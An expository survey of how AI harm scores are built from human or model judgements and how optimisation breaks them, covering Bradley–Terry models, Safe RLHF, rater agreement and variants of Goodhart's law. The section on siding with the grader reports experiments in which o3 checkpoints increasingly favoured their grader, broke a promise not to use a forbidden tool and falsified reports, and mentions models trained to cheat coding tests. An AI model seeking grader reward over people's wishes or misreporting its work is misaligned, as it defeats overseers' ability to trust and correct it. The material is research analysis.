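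Lewis-Sandy's condition treats the three lists as arrows. If the angle between s and c plus the angle between s and Δ is at most 90°, an action that doesn't lower the score can't lower community welfare. Here the angles are about 60° and 45°, which add up to 105°, so the condition doesn't rule out a fall in community welfare. If the second person lost only half a unit, the angle between s and Δ would be about 27°, the total would be 87°, and community welfare would rise by 0.065.

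The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If both people gained one unit, the angles would again add up to 105°, but community welfare would rise by 1.37. Wrong weights do damage only when the agent can trade an overweighted person's welfare for an underweighted person's. Such losses can also accumulate, so repeating the original action ten times would raise the score by 10 and lower community welfare by 3.7.

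To use the condition, a designer has to know c. Lewis-Sandy suggests estimating it from surveys, public deliberation or people's choices. Manski observes that economists usually choose the weights and the rule for combining utilities themselves, and that they could ask people which rule they prefer. But people may disagree about the rule, and someone would then have to choose how to combine their answers.

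## Learning a harm score from human or model judgements

Welfare weights are useful only if there are harm scores to multiply. A designer can calculate the score for a car crash from impact speed, but no sensor measures the harm when a chatbot answers a suicidal user badly or an AI agent emails someone's medical records to the wrong client. In these cases, designers usually ask people or other AI models to judge the harm, then train a model to predict their judgements.

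The designer writes a definition of harm, collects judgements of example outputs, and fits a model to those judgements. The model, a welfare map whose input is text, gives any new output a harm score, which the designer combines with a helpfulness score.

The definition of harm usually concerns risk. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 categories of harm and counts an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). In both cases, the raters see only text, so they have to guess what would happen to the user or to anyone else, and the fitted model learns to predict those guesses.

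### What comparisons leave open

Many designers ask raters which of two answers is worse, because people find it hard to put a consistent number on a single answer. Let C(x, y) be the harm score of answer y to prompt x. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater picks y₁ as more harmful than y₂ with probability σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts C to make this loss as small as possible on average:

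L = −log σ(C(x, y_more) − C(x, y_less))

Here y_more is the answer that the rater judged more harmful. If raters judge the same answer more harmful 90% of the time, the best-fitting difference between the two harm scores is ln 9, or about 2.2.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 2.2 and 0 fit exactly as well as 102.2 and 100. The comparisons therefore can't show whether both answers are harmless, both are dangerous, or only one is dangerous. Raters also normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the unknown constant added to the scores may differ between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. A neural network will still score both, but the scores depend on how it happens to generalise.

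The missing zero point matters if the designer wants to set a limit on harm, but not if they only subtract C from a helpfulness score to rank answers to one prompt, because adding a constant to C doesn't change the ranking.

The unit is a separate problem because, as in the care robot example, choices show which option people prefer but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model, whose unit reflects only how consistently people choose, would treat the improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method using only such choices can always find the best available model, because the choices don't show whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a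 loss on another.

Five raters said how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They gave more than 25,000 amounts, and each judgement took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, so the amounts contain information that the choices lack.

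Each amount is still a difference between two answers, so it gives a unit but no zero point. The unit also doesn't measure welfare, because the raters didn't actually pay and they were pricing a better chatbot answer, which may be worth far more or less to the person the bad answer would hurt. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This puts the raters on one scale by assuming their judgements are equally spread out, much as setting everyone's best outcome to 1 assumes everyone has the same amount to gain.

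### Adding a zero point and a limit

Dai and colleagues wanted to limit harm, so they needed a harm score with a zero point. Their method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on a score learned from people's preferences. Raters labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the safety labels and harm rankings.

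The cost model's loss includes the comparison term above and adds this term for each answer:

−log σ(s · C(x, y))

where s is +1 if the rater labelled the answer harmful and −1 if harmless. A harmful answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its score is 2, and 2.13 if its score is −2. Training therefore pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues show that this is equivalent to comparing every answer with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

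The chatbot then learns to maximise E[R] subject to

E[C] + d ≤ 0

where d lets the designer tighten or loosen the limit. In practice, training maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d) and keeps adjusting the multiplier λ. While the average cost is too high, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the chatbot meets the limit, λ falls, so training doesn't keep sacrificing helpfulness for ever smaller reductions in harm. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier.

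After three rounds of training, the share of answers that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' own test prompts. But a limit on the average score allows harmless answers to offset a dangerous one. With d = 0, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +9 meet the limit. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit to apply to every answer, then switched to the average because the stricter version was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A designer could prevent the offsetting by replacing every negative score with zero before averaging. The ten answers would then average 0.9, which exceeds the limit.

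*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the trained chatbot is also not guaranteed to meet the limit on average, and proposes a version in which the limit holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot generates text. Both methods still depend on C, so neither can correct a cost model that misjudges harm.

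### Labelled harm in adventure games

An agent can do harm through a series of choices, none of which looks serious by itself. In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests such agents on text-based choose-your-own-adventure games. The agent reads a scene and picks one of the listed actions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a given action always leads to the same next scene, and that each scene has fixed labels. A program can therefore score a whole game by looking up the labels.

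*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes three groups of labels besides the game's points and achievements: thirteen kinds of ethical violation, power, and disutility, which is the extent to which the agent's actions reduce other characters' well-being. Subtracting disutility from game points gives an objective of the general form, own reward minus weighted harm, with labels in place of measurements.

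Mistakes in the labels then carry over into the score. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a model for detecting misbehaviour, reports that the labels limit how well any detector can appear to do on these games. In one scene, taking an afternoon nap counts as more power-seeking than posing as a rich guest to get past a list, possibly because the power score adds up physical power, money, influence and the agent's own well-being, which a nap might improve.

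### Severity grades and written rubrics

OpenAI trained earlier models mainly to decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. For GPT-5, released in 2025, it introduced what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. Two reward models each grade an answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the chatbot's reward is

r = h · s

A severe or definite violation of the written policy gets a safety grade of 0, full compliance gets 1, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The table applies the formula to invented grades for four possible answers to one risky request.

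| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer, borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| General overview with safer alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Because the grades are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, though it can make up for a borderline one, as in the second row. An unexplained, unhelpful refusal gets the same reward as the severe violation, although only the violation endangers anyone. OpenAI's helpfulness grade reduces this problem by giving credit for clear reasons and constructive alternatives. The safety grade also can't go below 0, so making a severe violation more dangerous doesn't lower the reward further. The injury curves for cars have the same weakness at high speeds.

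Graders that follow written rules are now common. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of safe-completions, a reasoning model read each answer and applied the policy for that kind of request. They mention Rule-Based Rewards, an earlier OpenAI method that splits a policy into clauses and gives feedback on each. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as describing a similar aim, to prefer answers that comply with policy and are more helpful.

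A grader that uses the policy can only measure whether an answer follows it. OpenAI therefore ran a second check in which a model graded harm without seeing the policy. The four-level scale combined how bad the harm could be with how likely it was. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an older model trained to refuse, were graded as moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. The reward may not explain all of this difference, because the models also differ in many other ways.

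The fairer comparison is between two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen the policy rated 90% of answers as safe for the model trained with the new graded reward, and 87% for the model given refusal training. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second's in 30%. In this test, the graded reward therefore improved helpfulness more than safety.

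### How far raters agree

A score learned from judgements can be no more consistent than the judgements it learns from. In Dai and colleagues' project, raters agreed 66.5% of the time about safety and 69.0% about helpfulness, but only 61.7% of the time when a single question covered both. This is a good argument for measuring harm separately.

Trained raters do not always do better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot answers about mental health after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Their agreement on the severity of potential harm, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.001, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across all the scales, they disagreed more on answers about suicide and self-harm than on answers about attention deficit disorder.

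That result makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Alpha compares the differences between raters with the differences between answers, so if most answers get similar grades, small disagreements are enough to bring it close to zero. On severity, the psychiatrists' grades typically differed from their average by about half a point on a five-point scale. A designer could still use such grades to catch an unusually dangerous answer, but not to rank ordinary ones.

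Other studies also find that most disagreements are small. In *FIGS* (2026), raters using a four-point severity scale gave the same grade only 53 to 55% of the time, but were within one point of each other 92 to 95% of the time. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that raters most often disagreed about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, and rarely gave grades at opposite ends of the scale.

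Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement on a similar subject. Six clinicians assessed 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and their alpha was 0.77. An AI grader using the same form reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view.

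Some serious errors don't show up in the averages. The most common disagreement between two clinicians, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four AI graders tested missed between 15 and 23% of the cases that a majority of the clinicians put in the high-harm category. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so clinicians elsewhere might agree with the form less.

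Raw percent agreement can make a grader look better than it is. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI grader with two experts on whether counselling dialogues were harmful. They agreed on 78 to 87% of judgements, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. If agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.36, chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. Chance agreement is this high when most of the dialogues are harmful, because a grader that calls nearly everything harmful will usually be right.

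### Disagreement about facts and about values

If two raters disagree about whether an answer would lead a patient to stop taking medication, their disagreement is factual, and evidence about what patients do could settle it. More evidence may not help if they agree on the likely effects but disagree about how much risk is acceptable in return for a warmer conversation.

The psychiatrists' interviews show disagreements of the second kind. On the scale for how well the chatbot explained its limits, Expert C gave a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Expert C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where Expert A gave a 4. Averaging these grades gives a 3, which matches neither expert's standard. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more raters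 or better averaging would not remove such differences.

But part of the dispute is about missing facts. Expert C wanted the reminder because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or what help they can get. This is another example of hidden context, and some of the disagreement might disappear if raters knew more about the user.

Ordinary people's judgements of harm also vary with their backgrounds. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings. Background and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Asking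 people for their judgements is therefore better than inferring them from their backgrounds.

A detailed form such as Bentley and colleagues' can raise agreement by turning a value judgement into a question of fact. For example, clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis line number, and whoever wrote the form has already decided that omitting it is a serious failure. High agreement then shows that people apply the form consistently, but the form could still leave out something that matters to users.

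Designers can instead collect the two kinds of judgement separately, as EQ-5D does. People with relevant evidence would estimate how likely each outcome is, and another group would judge how bad it would be. Asking the same rater for both may not work. The psychiatrists graded severity and likelihood on separate scales, but the two sets of grades correlated at 0.91, which suggests the psychiatrists were mostly recording one overall impression of risk.

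### Siding with the grader

Even if a grader is consistent, a model trained on its scores may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, whether or not that is what people want. When the model believes the grader rewards what people want, its behaviour doesn't show which of the two it is aiming for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

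The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The grader gap is

rate of the style in copy 1 − rate of the style in copy 2

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it.

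Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap between the grader and users grew between the early and late stages. It also grew when the researchers replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

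A second experiment put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
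| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed its behaviour little. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise most of the time. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

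Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known behaviours. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two of the models to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

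The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the released version of o3 had safety training that these stages lacked. None of the experiments used a harm score. If a model treated a harm grader the same way, it would avoid whatever it believed the grader penalised, and during training it could score as well as a model that avoided actual harm.

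## What optimisation does to an imperfect harm score

Training favours whatever behaviour gets the best harm score, whether because the behaviour does little harm or because the score has a large error. Goodhart's law can therefore apply even to a score that tracks harm well in ordinary data.

Suppose a program listens to residents in a care home and estimates their distress from their voices, on a scale from 0 to 10. During a month of ordinary care, nurses find that its estimates are usually right. The designer then uses the estimates as a harm score and trains a care robot to keep the score low. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and its goal, and all four could affect this score.

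### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting the best score also selects for favourable measurement errors. If the robot tries 1,000 daily routines and keeps the one with the lowest score, that routine is probably good, but luck probably also lowered its score, such as a noisy fan drowning out a few groans. The residents are therefore likely to be more distressed than the score indicates. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

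Extremal Goodhart occurs when the best scores lie outside the range in which the designer checked the measure. Between 3 and 7, a quieter voice may well mean less distress, but a score of 0 could come from a resident who is unconscious. The measure can fail outside the checked range because the designer fitted too simple a curve, or because a different process takes over at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional errors to interpolation and extremal errors to extrapolation, and notes that extremal errors are harder to anticipate.

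In causal Goodhart, an action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Distress makes residents cry out, and their cries raise the score. A robot can lower the score without relieving distress by training residents to speak softly, so that distress no longer makes them cry out, or by editing the stored number directly. Even a helpful action can weaken the relationship. Warm rooms may make residents both happier and calmer in voice, but once every room is warm, the remaining differences in voice are less closely related to welfare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

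Adversarial Goodhart occurs when somebody else with different goals manipulates the score. If the home's manager gets a bonus for low distress scores, he may tell residents not to complain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out because its models were not capable enough to use such strategies, and warned that its results might break down for models that were. The experiments in which later versions of o3 sided with their grader suggest that this warning now matters.

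*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional effects don't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because luck can make the best option look better than it is without making it a bad choice.

### Score equals welfare plus error

The simplest model shows why. Let S be a score for which higher is better, such as the negative of a harm score, and let

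S = W + X

where W is welfare and X is the error. Suppose that W and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If an option scores 4, welfare and error must add up to 4. Because they have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, so the expected value of each is 2. With unequal variances,

E[W | S = s] = s · Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(X))

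Expected welfare still rises with the score, so the option with the highest score remains the best choice, though it is probably half as good as its score indicates.

This correction can change which option the robot should choose if some options are easier to measure than others. Suppose one routine scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.1. After the correction, their expected welfare is 2 and about 2.7, so the robot should choose the routine with the lower score. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it.

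The calculation assumes that the size of the error has nothing to do with welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption for variables that are jointly normal. If welfare has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, then the expected welfare of options that score above a high threshold m is roughly

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

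With equal variances, this is still half the threshold, whatever the covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that welfare varies more than error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25, so higher scores go with lower welfare on average. When everything is jointly normal, the score would also be negatively correlated with welfare in ordinary data, so the designer could notice the direction of the effect before training.

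### Heavy tails

Very large errors are more likely when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. A power law is one example. If an error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 5 once in 125 cases and 10 once in 1,000, and each doubling of x makes the chance only eight times smaller. By comparison, a normal error with a variance of 1 exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million cases and practically never exceeds 10.

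The power-law error averages 1.5, so subtracting 1.5 gives an error that averages zero. The table compares this shifted error with the normal error. In both cases, welfare is normal with a variance of 1 and independent of the error.

| Score | Expected welfare with normal error | Expected welfare with power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
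| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the power-law error, expected welfare rises as the score improves, but only up to a point. After that, it falls back towards zero, the average for a randomly chosen option.

For example, an option can score 10 with a welfare of 5 and an error of 5, or with a welfare of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first is about 70 billion times more likely, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two fairly extreme ones. With the power-law error, the second is about 27,000 times more likely. Extreme scores are also much more common with the power-law error, where about one option in 1,500 scores above 10, compared with fewer than one in a trillion with the normal error.

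A designer who chose between these two scores by their correlation with welfare in ordinary data would pick the worse one for an agent that optimises hard. The power-law error has a variance of 0.75, so the score with that error has an overall correlation with welfare of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the score with the normal error.

### What the tail theorems establish

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this model with several pairs of distributions. They assumed that the error is independent of the goal and examined the options with the highest scores. The table gives three of their results and a case from Majka and El-Mhamdi in which welfare and error depend on each other.

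| Welfare | Error | Expected welfare as the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when welfare is low | Falls to its minimum |

The thickness of the error's tail relative to that of welfare therefore matters, as well as the error's own shape. If a few actions do enormous good and the score's errors are smaller, an extreme score is good evidence of high welfare.

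El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule doesn't hold in all of their own examples. In one where both quantities follow power laws, the rule would put the start of the decline at about the top one in 256, but it actually begins at about the top one in four million.

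If the error is not independent of welfare, optimising the score can greatly reduce welfare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which expected welfare falls without limit as the score rises, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of welfare. The error's tail is thickest where welfare is lowest, so the highest scores go to the worst outcomes. A distress program would have this fault if its rare, very large errors mostly concerned residents in the worst condition.

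They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past content changes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings, the measure correlated with the goal at 0.8. The setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539. They describe this evidence as suggestive rather than compelling because their model of the user is very simple.

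### When staying close to the original model is not enough

Developers who train chatbots on learned scores usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The standard measure of distance is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. Developers hope that a model that stays close will produce only the kinds of answers on which the score is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the penalty can fail to protect against errors in the score if those errors have a heavy tail.

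The power law above illustrates their argument. About one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A model that produced such answers 1% of the time would raise its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead produced one answer in 100,000 with an error above a million, the average would still rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be about 0.0003. Making the errors larger and rarer in this way keeps the gain in score while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. Almost all the model's answers stay the same, so average welfare hardly changes.

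By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the penalty raises expected welfare when the error and welfare are independent and both have light tails. If welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare can rise without limit too. Their theorem for heavy tails shows only that high-scoring, useless models exist near the starting model, and they acknowledge that training may find a different high-scoring model.

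They then tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were light-tailed, but its rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would reward unusually highly. If a model produced the best text they found in 1% of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. That is far from the large gain in reward at a small KL divergence that the theorem describes.

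These results are reassuring about the two models tested. They don't rule out extreme rewards for untested strings, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The tests also measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of the error, although a light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error.

The more serious gap is the assumption that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. They cite experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* where optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true performance. Light tails and independence together should have prevented that, so they suspect that errors and quality are related, though they allow for other explanations.

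One of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. Welfare is normal with a variance of 1. The score is exact for options with welfare below −1 or above 1, but has a normal error with a variance of 4 for those in between. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in the middle range with large positive errors. As the score rises, expected welfare tends to 1, not to 0 as the paper says, because options near the top of that range need smaller errors to reach a given score. Even extremely high scores therefore correspond to an expected welfare of only about 1. This pattern of error is plausible for a harm score learned from human judgements, since people in *PluriHarms* disagreed most about prompts of middling and fairly high harmfulness.

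Majka and El-Mhamdi state in their abstract that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, both tails are light and expected welfare still stops rising, so the result cannot be extended to all light-tailed variables.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed one constructed case with heavy-tailed errors, the last one in the table above. Average welfare is 1, and large errors tend to occur where welfare is low. Expected welfare falls roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where m is the score threshold, η is the smallest possible error and b sets how quickly the error's tail thins out. With η = 1 and m = 10, expected welfare is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5. A thinner tail makes the result worse because the same large error implies even lower welfare, whereas the pattern for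 independent errors is the opposite. The form of the dependence can therefore matter more than the thickness of the tail, but this case doesn't show which form to expect in a real harm score.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from this line of work that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. The theorems support the claim about the breaking point, in that a correlation measured on ordinary data cannot reveal it. The paper also claims that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default, but this needs evidence about the errors in real scores, which the theorems don't supply.

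### Parts of welfare that the score leaves out

So far the error has been random. A more predictable error arises when the score omits part of welfare, as when a score for physical injury leaves out pain. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed what happens when everything people value competes for limited resources.

In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes, and a constraint limits how much of them all is possible at once. The agent's score depends on only some of the attributes. In their main example, a content recommender, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. The same arithmetic could describe a care home that measures pain relief and physical safety but not company or independence.

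| Stage | Pain relief | Safety | Company | Independence | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early in training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the score moves resources to neglected needs, and welfare rises. In the last step, the robot gives up all remaining company and independence to raise the score by 0.14.

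Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum. If any company remained, the agent could still raise the score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for pain relief, so that state could not be final.

Welfare can rise even when optimisation reaches the minimum. If the home had started with one unit of each attribute, welfare would have risen from 4 to 14.14. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. The states with at least a given level of utility must form a bounded set, so that no attribute can grow forever while utility stays at or above that level. If an unmeasured attribute can also fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level the designer chooses.

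The theorems assume that more of a measured attribute always raises the score. Many harm scores don't work like this, because they stay at zero once nobody has suffered a measured loss. If the care home's score stopped rising at 5 units of pain relief and 5 of safety, the robot would gain nothing from that score by providing more of either. But the general objective also contains a reward for the agent's own task, which may have no such ceiling. A robot rewarded for every room it cleans could still take time away from company and independence to clean more rooms.

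According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the reviewers' concerns included the relevance of the results to current real-world settings. The paper's model assumes an agent that keeps optimising until it can improve no further, which a real agent may never do. But its explanation of the direction of the effect doesn't require that assumption, because whenever measured and unmeasured parts of welfare compete for resources, an agent that responds only to the measured parts has a reason to shift resources towards them.

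### Experiments in reinforcement learning

The theorems describe what can happen at the limit of optimisation. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in many small simulated worlds to find out how often true performance falls before optimisation reaches that limit. They used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and worlds with up to 512 states and random rules for moving between them.

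In each world, they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and others far from it. They trained agents on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full pressure than at some lower pressure.

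That figure counts drops of any size and depends on the mixture of worlds and rewards that the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often a harm score for a real robot would fail. But the rewards were random and the worlds were simple, so the effect doesn't require an ingenious agent or a carefully designed trap.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. They treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

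A two-dimensional version shows how a proxy goes wrong. Let x be how often a care robot helps residents to walk and y how often it keeps them in their chairs. Both lower the number of falls, which the score rewards, but staying in a chair lowers welfare:

score = 2x + y, welfare = 2x − y

The robot can raise x to at most 1 and y to at most 3. Starting from zero, it follows the direction in which the score rises fastest, adding two units of x for each unit of y.

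| Point | x | y | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on walking | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest score | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

Welfare rises with the score up to the first limit. After that, the robot can't provide any more help with walking, so it can improve the score only by keeping residents in their chairs, and welfare falls below its starting level.

The angle between the two directions is about 53°. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the angle is less than 90° and training starts away from the edges, the true reward rises along the first stretch of the training path. Each time the path meets a new edge, it turns, and the true reward may then fall. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely, while more optimisation makes it more likely because the path meets more edges. Stopping training early can avoid the fall but may also give up some true reward.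 This explanation is about how the available actions change during training, whereas Lewis-Sandy's condition about angles in the village example applied to a single given action.

### Detail, capability and catastrophe

A more detailed harm score should leave an agent fewer ways to do damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculated how much detail the score would need for a highly capable agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Their theorem applies to rewards that depend only on outcomes, such as a score for injuries, and not to rules that judge actions directly.

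Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of agent. One acts without any information about the world or what people want. A humanoid robot with random settings, for instance, would probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. The other understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and might rearrange the world in ways nobody could live with. They assume that the second agent gets much worse results on average, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two agents' results.

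To stay above the threshold, the score must contain at least this much information about what people want, measured in bits:

(1/p) · D(v ‖ q)

Here v is the safety threshold, and q is slightly above the average value achieved by pursuing the best arbitrary goal, to allow for how much that value varies. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability q. The highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds the agent might face, is p.

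With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the score needs at least 4 million bits. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to reach a particular good outcome that the designer describes, so the score must cover enough alternatives for the agent to find a good one it can reach.

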